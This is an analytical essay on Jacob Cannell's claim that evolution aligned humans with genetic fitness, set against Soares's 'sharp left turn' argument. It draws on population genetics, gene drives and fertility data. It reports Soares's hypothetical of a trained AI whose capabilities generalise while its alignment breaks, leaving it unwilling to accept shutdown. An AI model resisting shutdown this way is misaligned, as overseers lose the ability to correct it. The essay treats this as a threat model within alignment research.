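# Jacob Cannell's claim that evolution solved human alignment

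## The evolution argument and Cannell's answer to it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The field has few precedents, and its writers often cite human evolution as one. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, yet over millions of years it produced humans, who can reason about almost anything and who invented contraception. Many writers on AI treat this as a warning. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, treated it as good news, because humans have multiplied far beyond any other ape and so the human brain is a great success when judged by reproduction. He published the piece in October 2023 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the alignment debate. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, lists Cannell's piece among the works it responds to.

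### The terms of the argument

An optimizer is a process that searches through possibilities and keeps the ones that score well by some standard, called its outer objective. Natural selection is an optimizer, even though it has no mind or foresight. Organisms differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and the variants that leave more descendants make up more of the next generation. AI training is also an optimizer. Software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network and keeps the adjustments that improve a score the developers chose.

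The usual candidate for what natural selection optimizes is inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives who share those genes. The biologist William Hamilton formulated the idea mathematically in 1964. A gene variant that makes its bearer help a relative can spread when r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the number of offspring the relative gains, and c is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a variant that makes its bearer give up one child can spread if this lets a sister raise more than two extra. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their genes with humans, as Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), but r concerns only the variants that differ between members of a breeding population.

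An optimizer sometimes produces another optimizer. Evolution, for example, produced the human brain, which compares possible plans and picks those it rates highly. Alignment researchers call the second optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and they call it inner misalignment when the mesa-optimizer pursues something other than the outer objective that shaped it.

Yudkowsky's essay is an early statement of the evolution argument, and it explains how human desires could diverge from inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Apes could not foresee that eating fatty food in autumn would get them through the winter to mate in spring, but a built-in liking for fat steered their behaviour from minute to minute and correlated with reproduction over the long run. Such a goal is called a proxy, and the standard examples are food, sex and status. When the ancestors of modern humans became able to plan, they planned how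 to get more of what they already liked. Replacing all those likings with a single desire for IGF would have required a far larger redesign of the brain, and no human had the concept of IGF before the twentieth century.

### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases a forecast on this history. He expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose skill carries over to fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, until it threatens the world more or less single-handedly. It would not need practice at each task. He notes that humans reached the moon without first being selected over generations for skill at rocket engineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn", a sudden, broad gain in an AI's capabilities that breaks its alignment. The AI would not need to rewrite its own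 code, since humans outstrip other animals without being able to rewrite their brains.

Soares's central analogy is to apes, which ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and could not do either for a more abstract reason. Humans could work out which meals and matings would serve their inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) and act on the answer. Instead they "invent condoms", in his phrase, and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Someone who had watched only the apes would have seen behaviour that fitted the outer objective rather well, and could easily have mistaken that fit for a deeper alignment with the objective.

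Soares then imagines the same mistake at an AI company. Its engineers use video games and simulations to train a system to follow goals stated in English, to let designated characters remove it from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape. It also learns to answer moral questions correctly. The engineers conclude that alignment was easy. After the left turn, what the system learned about thinking accurately still works in the new conditions, but it is no longer willing to accept shutdown.

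Soares also explains, without relying on the apes, why ability should carry over when alignment does not. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think well, so training pushes any sufficiently capable system towards them, but that these lessons do not determine what the system is trying to achieve. In his account, nothing comparable pulls its aims towards those of its developers, and almost any other aim gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Cannell's post attacks the evolution analogy. If it succeeds, Soares loses his one historical case of a process that produced general intelligence, but his argument about what training teaches would need a separate rebuttal.

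### Cannell's reply

Cannell accepts the vocabulary and the basic worry. A powerful optimizing process might produce a mesa-optimizer that takes over and ruins the outcome by the standard of the process that made it. His question is whether this happened to evolution, and his argument that it did not runs as follows:

1. Evolution's outer objective is something like gene replication count, the number of copies of the genes that define humans.
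2. In the AI case, failure means human extinction, a score of zero or close to it. Inner misalignment in human evolution should therefore have shown itself as a human score near zero.
3. Humans in fact score more than four orders of magnitude, or over ten thousand times, above a typical species of great ape.
4. The rise of powerful brains was therefore an alignment success.

Cannell does not insist on an exact definition in the first premise. He argues in a footnote that humans are a success under any reasonable one, though his critics deny that natural selection favours total gene count at all. The argument depends more on the second premise than its wording suggests. That premise sets the threshold for success just above extinction and applies it to the species as a whole, whatever its individual members do. Cannell adds that evolution could have visibly failed this test by leaving the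 ruins of earlier intelligent species that stopped reproducing.

Cannell accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", which is to call a design a failure because one detail looks odd, without checking the design's score. The odd detail here is that human brains do not calculate IGF. Cannell thinks a brain that calculated only IGF would probably have been a stupid design. In a later exchange he argued that because the brain runs on only about 20 watts, a tangle of proxies works better than explicit calculation.

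Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same detail. He agreed that a creature that pursued IGF but knew no biology would "fall flat on its face". But he thought that a brain born with the relevant knowledge could work in principle, and that evolution failed to build one because it cannot overhaul an architecture all at once. Cannell calls evolution a "superhuman optimizer" whose designs are often beyond human understanding. Neither offers a test that would distinguish a clever compromise from a clumsy one, and the high human score fits both accounts.

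Cannell next argues that evolution built many layers of protection against inner misalignment, and that each may fail in many individuals, even in most, without harming the species. Selection works through such failures anyway, since it requires some variants to do worse than others. He does not list the layers in the post or say how often each one fails. The claim is therefore an inference from the outcome (the species flourished, so something must have protected it) and gives that outcome little independent support.

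One layer he does describe is the conscious desire some people have for descendants. He points to the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and to the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply". In the later exchange he added men who go to great lengths to father children by sperm donation, unpaid and in some cases at the risk of prison. He argues that if the other safeguards began to fail too often, the genes behind this drive would become more common and the population would recover. Such people do exist, but the recovery depends on the drive being heritable and on selection having many generations to act. A commenter under Cannell's post objected that humans may end biological life long before the descendants of sperm donors take over the gene pool. Cannell answered that this was a prediction of doom, and that only what has already happened counts as evidence.

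The claim is older than Cannell's post. A comment beneath Soares's article had already called the ape analogy bizarre, given how far humans outdo other apes on any measure of IGF. It also made the fair point that using condoms is weak evidence that people have abandoned the objective, because an unwanted child often does nothing for its parents' IGF. Comments under two October 2022 posts compared nearly ten billion humans with a few million other great apes. They credited evolution with solving alignment twice, by aligning brains with inclusive fitness and by aligning brains with one another through altruism among kin. Cannell probably wrote all of these comments, though the evidence is circumstantial. Their arguments reappear in his post, and two of their themes, altruism and human "empowerment", are also central to the work on the jacob_cannell profile.

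He restated the case more formally within days of publishing it, in a dialogue with one of his critics, a LessWrong writer who uses the name TekhneMakre. In Cannell and TekhneMakre's *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), he lets W stand for the state of the world, B for how good a state is by the lights of human brains, and E for how good it is by the standard of evolution. For roughly ten thousand years brains have done most of the reshaping of the world, and they have done it in the direction of B:

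W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

Here W[0] is the world at the start, W[T] is the world now, and "opt" stands for all that human effort. Cannell then scores the result by the other standard:

E(W[T]) = large

If B and E had conflicted strongly, millennia of work towards B should have lowered E. E rose instead, so Cannell concludes that any misalignment had a small net effect. This is a reasonable claim about the past. The trends in B and E don't limit how much higher E might be if brains had aimed at it directly, but Cannell doesn't need such a limit because he considers perfect alignment a fantasy and unnecessary for success.

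### How large is the human score?

The third premise can be checked by comparing population sizes. *Eight billion people* (Wills, 2022) reports that world population reached 8 billion on 15 November 2022, up from 2.5 billion seventy years before and less than a third of a billion in AD 1. It is now about 8.2 billion or slightly more. Estimates of the chimpanzee population range from roughly 100,000 to 300,000, and no other great ape is much more numerous. Using the higher estimate gives about 27,000 humans for every chimpanzee, a difference of 4.4 orders of magnitude, so Cannell's "more than four" is correct on these numbers.

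The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. The October 2022 comments used "a few million" for the other great apes. Another possible baseline is the Neanderthals, a close relative with a large brain. The Conversation's *8 billion people* (2022) puts their population at only about 10,000 at any one time.

| Humans | Baseline | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (today) | 300,000 chimpanzees | 27,000 | 4.4 |
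| 8.2 billion (today) | 100,000 chimpanzees | 82,000 | 4.9 |
| 8.2 billion (today) | 3 million great apes | 2,700 | 3.4 |
| 8.2 billion (today) | 10,000 Neanderthals | 820,000 | 5.9 |
| 2.5 billion (about 1952) | 300,000 chimpanzees | 8,300 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 billion (AD 1) | 300,000 chimpanzees | 1,000 | 3.0 |

Humans look successful in every row, with a lead of at least a thousandfold. Cannell's argument requires only a score well above zero, so a lead ten times smaller would not weaken it.

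The ratio is still an awkward measure of what brains achieved. Part of it reflects the decline of apes as people hunted them and cleared their forests, which raises the ratio even when the human population doesn't grow. Against 300,000 chimpanzees, humans reached a lead of four orders of magnitude only when their population hit 3 billion, around 1960, whereas brains of modern size are hundreds of thousands of years old. For nearly all of that time, people with such brains were not especially numerous. Cannell would reply that the population explosion is his point, since it came as human powers of optimization grew, but it does make the spectacular part of his evidence very recent.

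Headcount also favours small animals, and a commenter under Cannell's post suggested total body mass as a fairer measure. This changes little in the comparison with chimpanzees, which weigh nearly as much as the average human when children are included. But humans no longer rank first among mammals, because cattle, though fewer than people, are so much heavier that their combined mass is greater. This counts against Cannell's further claim, in a footnote, that humans are probably the most successful mammal species ever. The commenter explained that cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food. That is true, and it shows that a species can score very high on this measure for reasons unrelated to its own brain. Human brains, by contrast, devised the farming and medicine behind the growth in human numbers.

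## What evolution selects for

Cannell's argument starts from the premise that natural selection favours abundance, the total number of copies of a gene. In the comments under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre replied that selection favours relative frequency, a gene variant's share of the population's gene pool. The two usually rise together, because a variant that helps its carriers reproduce gains both copies and share. TekhneMakre gave a hypothetical case in which they diverge.

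A hypothetical gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but each copy makes every member reproduce slightly more. If selection made species more abundant, B should spread and A should vanish. TekhneMakre answered that A spreads until every member carries it, even if that drives the species extinct, and that B disappears. Another commenter offered to give up this view if someone could show, by simulation or a convincing argument, that B would become common.

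### Gene A in numbers

Suppose that each individual has a single copy of the gene, as in the haploid models of population genetics, and let p be A's relative frequency. A non-carrier leaves 1.1(1 − 0.3p) offspring and a carrier leaves 5% more than that. While A is rare, the population grows by about 10% a generation, and as A becomes common everyone's output drops. The carriers' share of the next generation is their offspring divided by all offspring:

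p' = 1.05p / (1 + 0.05p)

The factor 1.1(1 − 0.3p) has dropped out, because it multiplies the output of carriers and non-carriers alike. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers therefore grows by 5% each generation, whatever happens to the total. A goes from 1% to 99% in about 190 generations. With a starting population of one million, the model gives these figures:

| Generation | Frequency of A | Offspring per head | Population | Copies of A |
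|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.10 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 82 | 36% | 1.00 | 260 million | 94 million |
| 135 | 88% | 0.85 | 2.3 million | 2 million |
| 189 | 99% | 0.81 | about 60 | about 60 |

The population starts to shrink once p passes about 0.36. When every individual carries A, the population shrinks by about 19% per generation, and it dies out about twenty generations after the last row. The last column is awkward for Cannell because A ends with far fewer copies than it started with, even though selection favours it in every generation.

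The size of the harm does not affect how fast A spreads, though if the harm were 5% instead of 30%, the population would keep growing. B fails because its rivals share equally in the help it gives. The population in this model has no ceiling, and A spreads during the boom as well as the collapse, so the argument does not need a niche of fixed capacity. TekhneMakre thought it did, and unnecessarily conceded that selection comes closer to favouring gene count while a niche is still filling up.

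The same cancellation is built into the general mathematics of selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains an identity that George Price derived for the change in the average value of any trait z from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term is selection, the covariance between the trait and fitness. The second covers systematic differences between parents and their offspring. Fitness, w, is a parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one. Shares sum to one in both generations, so average fitness is one whether the population grows or shrinks. To apply this to gene A, let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. When half the population carries A, the covariance is about 0.012, so A's frequency rises by 1.2 percentage points, and the 30% harm does not enter the calculation.

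### Gene drives and evolutionary suicide

Geneticists have built something close to gene A. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome in the cells that make eggs and sperm, so that far more than the usual half of the offspring inherit it. In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) tested a drive that disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two copies of the drive are sterile. The team introduced the drive into four large cages at a frequency of 12.5% or 25%. In all four, its frequency approached 100% and the population died out 245 to 311 days after the release, while two cages without the drive were still producing plenty of eggs. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, Kyrou, Hammond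 and colleagues (2018) had already reported the same outcome in small cages.

The result is more striking because the drive, unlike gene A, spreads through biased inheritance and gives its carriers no reproductive advantage. Hammond and colleagues estimated that females with one copy laid about 65% fewer eggs than normal if they had inherited it from their father.

A commenter under Cannell's post called such cases failure modes and doubted that they show what evolution selects for. The commenter objected that, by the standard of relative frequency, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. That is correct, and it is TekhneMakre's point. Such cases are failures by the standard of abundance, but whether that is the right standard is the question in dispute.

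Populations sometimes escape a gene drive. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* describes an earlier drive, aimed at a different fertility gene, that spread at first and then declined as resistant variants took over. Those variants spread because they left their own carriers fully fertile, and the benefit to the population was a side effect. The *doublesex* drive targets a sequence that tolerates almost no changes, so Hammond and colleagues found no working resistant variant, and nothing else saved the population.

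Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when adaptation drives a population to extinction. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* gives an example that works much like gene A. Soil microbes release an enzyme that breaks down food for all their neighbours. In a large, isolated population, selection always favours microbes that make less of the enzyme, until there is too little to keep the population alive. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that biologists have suspected a milder conflict in mammals, where selection for large bodies may raise the risk of extinction. But field evidence is thin. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, evolutionary suicide occurs in many ecological models, but empirical researchers have given it little attention.

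Losses short of extinction are easier to find. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, takes one from a textbook. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade out their neighbours. Once all the bushes have become trees, they shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did, because each puts so much of its resources into its trunk.

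### Where absolute numbers matter

Gene A's harm falls equally on everyone, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, work through a case in which one type does worse as it becomes more common. Average fitness rises at first and peaks when that type is at half its final frequency. Selection continues to make the type more common, and by the time it reaches its final frequency, average fitness has fallen back to where it was before the type appeared.

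Their second model adds crowding, and in it population size does matter. Any population that survives eventually just replaces itself, but the size it settles at depends on which types it contains. If two types live on entirely different resources, for instance, a mixed population can be twice as large as a population of either type alone.

Selection can even increase a population's size, a result that *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* credits to Charlesworth. Survival and fertility must fall as the total population grows, and the population must settle at a stable size. The type that prevails is then the one that can still replace itself under the most crowded conditions, so its spread raises the number of individuals the environment can hold. This is the best biological support for Cannell's premise, but it requires that the effects of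 crowding depend only on the number of individuals. It fails for gene A, the trees and the soil microbes, because in each case the effects depend on what kind of neighbours an individual has.

### Cannell's two replies

Cannell's first reply was that genes and species both replicate and so both evolve. A gene like A can succeed so well that it destroys its species, and he argued that this creates pressure for protection at the larger scale. His examples were organisms' defences against retroviruses and against transposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome.

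Selection between groups is real. Gardner shows that the covariance in Price's equation splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them, and that kin selection is another way of dividing the same quantity. If a species lives in scattered groups, the groups with few copies of A will grow faster, and this can outweigh A's advantage inside each group. But Cannell's examples can be explained without selection between species, because a gene elsewhere in the genome gains by suppressing a transposon that harms the body they share. *The Meaning of Death* states the usual view among evolutionary biologists, that groups adapt as groups only in exceptional circumstances because competition between individuals usually destroys the common good.

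TekhneMakre objected that nearly all the design of organisms happens within a species, without denying that species also compete. That seems right for something as intricate as a brain, because individuals compete in every generation, while selection between species happens only when a species splits or dies out.

Cannell's second reply was that the choice of measure is a nitpick, since humans score well on any reasonable one. Relative frequency within the species is a reasonable measure, but no species as a whole can score high or low on it. At any point in the genome, the shares of all the human variants add up to one, just as they did when there were a few hundred million people. They also add up to one in chimpanzees and in the last sixty carriers of gene A. Cannell says he needs only "a non failure score", and perhaps a constant is enough for that. But then every living species passes,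 and passing doesn't show whether brains were a success.

Cannell's reply is stronger when the comparison extends beyond one species. Gardner uses the term "arena of selection" for the set of things whose shares are being compared. If the arena is all the great apes, the human share is now above 99.9%, so Cannell can claim success in relative frequency as well as abundance. If it is all of life, human success is less clear. The LessWrong writer tailcalled argued in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that evolution also made bacteria and trees, and that there is arguably more of them than of us. Cannell's claim therefore holds for abundance and for competition among apes, but not for competition within a species, which produced most adaptations. The within-species measure doesn't make humanity a failure either, because it applies to individuals, and the question becomes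 whether they try to have descendants.

### General Evolution and lineage evolution

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre tried to explain the disagreement by distinguishing two processes. General Evolution is the tendency of patterns that become more common to dominate the world, whether they are genes, organisms or ideas. A lineage evolution is the history of one species, from the first life form through all its ancestors. TekhneMakre suggested that Cannell was comparing humanity as a whole with General Evolution, which humanity suits very well, while Soares was comparing individual humans with the evolution of their own lineage.

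Cannell thought the distinction didn't matter. He said that most innovation in a large company comes from competition inside it, and the company still largely optimizes for profit. This comparison assumes that internal competition serves the whole, which is what he has to show. Competition between employees serves profit when managers tie promotion to profit. When they don't, people get ahead in ways that hurt the company. Nothing in a species does the job of those managers, which is why gene A can spread.

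TekhneMakre then withdrew a different claim, that humans are misaligned with evolution's values. A utility function, in the sense that matters for alignment, ranks long-run futures from better to worse, as a person might rank a flourishing civilization above a dead planet. Evolution has no foresight and no such ranking, so it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with its values. TekhneMakre compared evolution to software that searches for faster chip layouts. The software optimizes, but it has no preferences about the rest of the world.

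Selection-misalignment replaced it. This occurs when a process selects strongly for X but produces an agent that can plan and pursue goals, and that agent pursues a different goal, Y. Y was a good proxy for X under the conditions in which selection took place, but under other conditions the agent may pursue Y at X's expense. TekhneMakre held that humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their lineage, and that the original warning still holds in this form.

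The restated objection is stronger because it no longer depends on what evolution "wants", so a large human population cannot refute it. But the restatement also limits what the human case can illustrate about AI. AI developers have views about the long-run future as well as a training score, while evolution had only the equivalent of the score. Human history therefore contains no example of an agent turning against its maker's considered goals.

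Cannell disagreed that evolution lacks a utility function. He argued that any optimizer spends energy to move a population in some direction, and that this direction is its utility function. For genetic evolution, that direction is fitness in the current environment. He also took DNA's high compressibility as physical evidence of past selection, since random sequences would not be compressible.

Evolution has a direction at each moment, but these directions need not add up to one lasting objective. Sotala describes a textbook example. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill off their unprotected rivals. When only protected bacteria are left, those that stop making the toxin save energy and spread. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither take over, which leaves the population open to the toxin again. No fixed score could rise at every step, because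 it would have to be higher at the end of the cycle than at the start, although the population is back where it began. Cannell's phrase "current environment" allows for this, but only by letting the objective change as the population does, and a changing objective can't serve as a fixed standard for judging ten thousand years of human history.

### Existence and traits

Two other writers have proposed different targets. Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, argued that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes that get copied, memorable ideas, useful tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. On this view, humanity may be doing "astonishingly well", because it might spread through the galaxies and last a very long time.

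One commenter replied that this was group selection relabelled as existence. Selection favours individuals who drive their group to extinction if their share of the group grows, and Price's equation has no term for total existence. Grace's proposal therefore fails as an account of how genes shaped the human brain. But Grace was describing something wider than genetics, and there the standard is too easy to meet. Another commenter observed that a universe in heat death would count as a triumph because it is very persistent.

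Sotala's proposal, which is closer to biology, is that evolution selects for particular traits and fitness measures how strongly it does so. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a pale colour. In one generation the pale variant goes from 60% to 67.5% of the gene pool. Each pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one 32.5. Those two numbers are fitnesses, but the breeder is selecting for paleness rather than fitness, and the numbers measure how strongly the breeding favours it. In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. English peppered moths were mostly pale, turned dark when factory soot blackened their surroundings, and became pale again when the air cleared. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) reaches a similar view more formally, finding that fitness can be read as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of four standard definitions, including inclusive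 fitness.

The commenter leogao accepted most of Sotala's facts but disputed the conclusion. When the breeder chooses a colour, that choice determines fitness. With wild moths the causation runs the other way, because soot changes which colour helps a moth survive, and the population's colour changes as a result. Survival and reproduction explain both colour changes, whereas a list of selected traits has to be rewritten for each one.

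That is a good reason to keep fitness as a description of what selection favours. *The purpose of adaptation* defends a related view, that selection makes organisms look as if their purpose were to maximize fitness. But the fitness that explains the spread of the dark moths is an advantage over other moths in the same wood. The dark variant would have spread just as fast if soot had been halving the total number of moths every year.

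## What counts as success

Cannell and his critics agree on most of the facts. Humans are very numerous, few people try to have as many descendants as they can, and birth rates are falling in most of the world. They disagree about what counts as success. Cannell judges the species as a whole by its results, and counts anything well clear of extinction as a success. Soares and TekhneMakre look at what individual people are trying to do. Some critics also compare how well humans have done with the best they could have done, and call a large shortfall a failure. These choices can be made separately, so someone could judge the whole species by its results, as Cannell does, and still think humans have done badly because they could have done much better.

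### The species or its members

TekhneMakre originally objected that people fail to spread their genes as widely as they could, and often know it. Cannell replied in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that individual failure is normal. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and he estimates that among humans over half of women and perhaps under half of men do. He treats a childless person as one of many experiments that didn't work out, whatever the reason. To him, dying young and choosing not to have children are both "failures of different organs or subsystems".

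The reason an individual leaves no descendants does matter if the question is what a mind is aiming at. A bull seal that loses every fight and dies without offspring was trying to mate, while a couple who use contraception all their lives could have had children and preferred not to. Only the couple are evidence that evolution produced a planner with some other goal. TekhneMakre's test is whether a childless individual would obviously have reproduced more just by trying, and for many modern humans the answer is yes.

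Judging success by the species as a whole has a different drawback. A commenter under Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* called it nearly vacuous to say that humanity as a whole is aligned with natural selection. Humanity is an evolving population, so the claim comes close to saying that natural selection is aligned with itself. Cannell's version isn't quite vacuous, because a species could become clever enough to stop reproducing and die out. Commenting on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he called the species' fitness score the single most correct measure of alignment success. But a species fails his test only by coming close to extinction, so whether evolution succeeded depends almost entirely on whether that is the right standard.

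### How high to set the bar

Cannell's formal argument uses two standards, evolution's (E) and the brain's own (B). Cannell argues that the world scores high on E after humans have spent millennia working towards B, and that this "bounds any misalignment" between the two standards.

Suppose E was 1 before brains and is 10,000 now. By Cannell's standard, that is a success. Now suppose that brains aimed directly at E could have reached 1,000,000. E would then be at 1% of what was attainable, and the mismatch between B and E would account for the missing 990,000 points, about 99 times what brains gained. A score of 10,000 rules out a mismatch bad enough to reduce E to nothing, but it doesn't limit how much a milder one could have lowered E.

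Cannell suggests that one could in principle measure alignment as the dot product of B and E, which captures how far they point the same way. In a simplified world where the score rises in a straight line,

gain in E = distance moved × cos θ

where θ is the angle between B and E. A gain of 10,000 could come from moving 10,000 units with B and E in perfect agreement. It could equally come from moving 1,000,000 units with B and E about 89.4 degrees apart, which is almost a right angle. Since human power over the world has grown so much, the second possibility is a live one. Cannell accepts that nobody can measure the alignment directly, and he thinks its degree is uninteresting without a threshold for success. That is a consistent position, but it supports "the misalignment was not fatal" rather than his stronger conclusion that it was small.

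Cannell has defended the low bar. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* asked him how much of the best possible future, by evolution's standard, would result if people succeeded in aligning a superintelligent AI with themselves. The commenter guessed about 1% and would call that a failure on evolution's part. Cannell answered that the maximum is an odd standard to measure against because it may be nearly unbounded. If the greatest attainable fortune is $100 trillion, he argued, someone with $100 billion has only 0.1% of it, but nobody would call that person a failure at being wealthy. He would even count the survival of a few million humans, in biological bodies or in detailed simulations, as a partial success, though that would be a fall of about 99.9% from today's population.

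Cannell is right that the arguments he set out to answer predict that AI will kill everyone, so a bar for success just above extinction suits that prediction. His wealth comparison is weaker because it ranks a billionaire against other people, whereas alignment concerns what an agent achieves for someone else. Even a rich client would have reason to complain if an investment manager earned only 1% of what the same money could have earned.

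Soares sets a much higher standard for success. In an essay arguing that humans aren't fitness maximizers, he distinguishes two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people regularly trade genetic fitness against other things they value. The second is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), the future would not be particularly good. He grants that people love their children, but he expects they would still love them if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon, so the love could persist without the genes. A powerful optimizer makes such gaps worse, because two goals that favor the same actions in ordinary conditions may lead to very different outcomes when pursued to extremes.

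### What people try to do

Soares uses hypothetical offers to show that people have goals other than IGF. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does a better job of finding safe, well-supplied places to live, using mechanical reasoning. Your appeal to potential mates wouldn't change. In a harsher version, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine devoted to spreading your genes. Most people would be horrified by the second offer, but a true fitness maximizer would be delighted. Soares concedes that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's IGF, because evolution would have found one.

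The evidence from behaviour is informal, and neither side gives numbers. TekhneMakre observes that few men are very interested in donating sperm, and that many people have sex while avoiding pregnancy even though they could raise a child. A commenter under Cannell's post said that if humans were more closely aligned, men would pay their life savings to donate sperm. The commenter added that the misalignment could also be much worse, since people might not care about biological children or kin at all.

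TekhneMakre lists several exceptions. The most prolific sperm donors mostly qualify, as do Genghis Khan, women who freely choose to have a dozen children, and Cline, a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm on patients. Cannell adds Elon Musk, who he thinks is on track for a very high IGF without consciously pursuing it. TekhneMakre rejects this example, arguing that someone optimizing hard for descendants would also be donating sperm. Cannell needs only a few such people to support his claim that a drive for descendants exists, but they don't show that it governs most people's plans.

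Contraception and low birth rates do not by themselves show that modern people have abandoned reproduction. Cannell notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives, so the human population grew enormously despite these methods. Low birth rates reflect both people's wishes and obstacles to having children. According to AZERTAC's *July 11 marks World Population Day* (2025), the United Nations Population Fund believes the real problem is that many people, especially the young, cannot have the children they want. Still, a couple who want two children and have only one were not trying to have as many as possible.

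### Proxies and social status

Cannell responds to the evidence on aims by arguing that "optimizing for IGF" can only mean doing so as well as a 20-watt brain can, which he takes to mean through proxies. He says the normal brain subconsciously compels people towards IGF. On this view, a person who wants sex, friends and healthy children, and never thinks about genes, is roughly what a good fitness optimizer should look like.

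This explains why selection would have favoured proxies under the conditions in which they evolved. It doesn't explain why they should keep working once those conditions change, or settle whether a brain could have held a more abstract goal, closer to IGF itself.

Eli Tyre thought he had found an example of such a goal. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, he pointed out that the markers of status, such as money, technical skill or military success, vary enormously between cultures. Yet people reliably learn what counts as high status around them and make plans lasting decades to gain status, even in careers that did not exist in the ancestral environment. The drive seems to have survived the shift to technological civilization. Tyre took this as good news about alignment and said it made him less confident that evolution had failed.

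The main problem is that selection favoured status only as a route to descendants. If developers try to give an AI one goal and it ends up firmly attached to a proxy, they have failed, however well the proxy generalizes. Tyre had raised a related worry, that he might be defining the target to fit the result. One commenter developed this worry, suggesting that people may first have had various inherited drives and only then coined "status" as a name for whatever those drives led them to seek. The commenter had learned that grooming is a marker of status in some primates, but this had not made the commenter want to be groomed.

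Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, proposed a mechanism that needs no inborn concept of status. In his account, the brain produces a reward when someone else, especially a friend or idol, has good feelings while thinking about or interacting with you. Learning then extends the reward to similar situations, such as approval on an internet forum. He thinks this mechanism works for certain social goals but not for an arbitrary concept like IGF.

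Tyre later called his own post "badly written" and clarified it. He wrote that evolution failed to align humans with IGF and that the status example doesn't show that alignment is easy. He was disputing one explanation of the failure, that evolution can instil only goals close to the senses, such as a taste for sugar, and so could never have produced a creature that wanted IGF. The human desire for status suggests that evolution can instil at least some abstract goals. That weakens the claim that Cannell's proxies were the only option, though Byrnes's account gives a reason to think IGF would have been much harder to instil than status.

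### Power and birth rates

TekhneMakre explains the size of the human population differently. People develop technology for many reasons, technology gives them power, and a more powerful species temporarily has more copies of its DNA. Power helps with nearly any goal, so population growth is weak evidence of which goal people had. A commenter under Grace's essay made the same argument about survival and settling the galaxy. The commenter would be far more optimistic about AI if developers only needed it to pursue something useful for almost any goal.

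Cannell objected to "temporarily" as one more prediction of doom, but the argument works without the word. Farmers and doctors may have raised the population because people wanted to eat and stay alive. In that case, the growth is a success by results but poor evidence that people were aiming at descendants. Their behavior once they are rich and secure is better evidence, because people with that aim should use some of their new wealth to raise larger families.

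Birth rates have mostly fallen. The United Nations puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. These are total fertility rates, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at that year's birth rates. The replacement rate, which keeps a population steady without migration, is about 2.1 in rich countries and nearer 2.20 worldwide, because more people die young in poor countries. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick believe that humanity has probably just dropped below the replacement rate, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They don't insist on the year. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the gap between fertility and replacement is a few hundredths of a child, which is less than the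 possible error in the statistics.

Fertility rates differ widely between countries. Wikipedia's *Total fertility rate* gives 6.1 for Niger in 2023, and the Pew Research Center cites a UN estimate of 1.6 for the United States in 2025. Singapore's rate fell to 0.87 that year despite its wealth, and *South Korea's fertility rate rises to four-year high* (2026) reports 0.80 for South Korea. More than two-thirds of people live in countries with fertility below replacement level, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, but the population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children. Cannell's preferred measure, the headcount, can therefore keep rising for decades after fertility falls below replacement.

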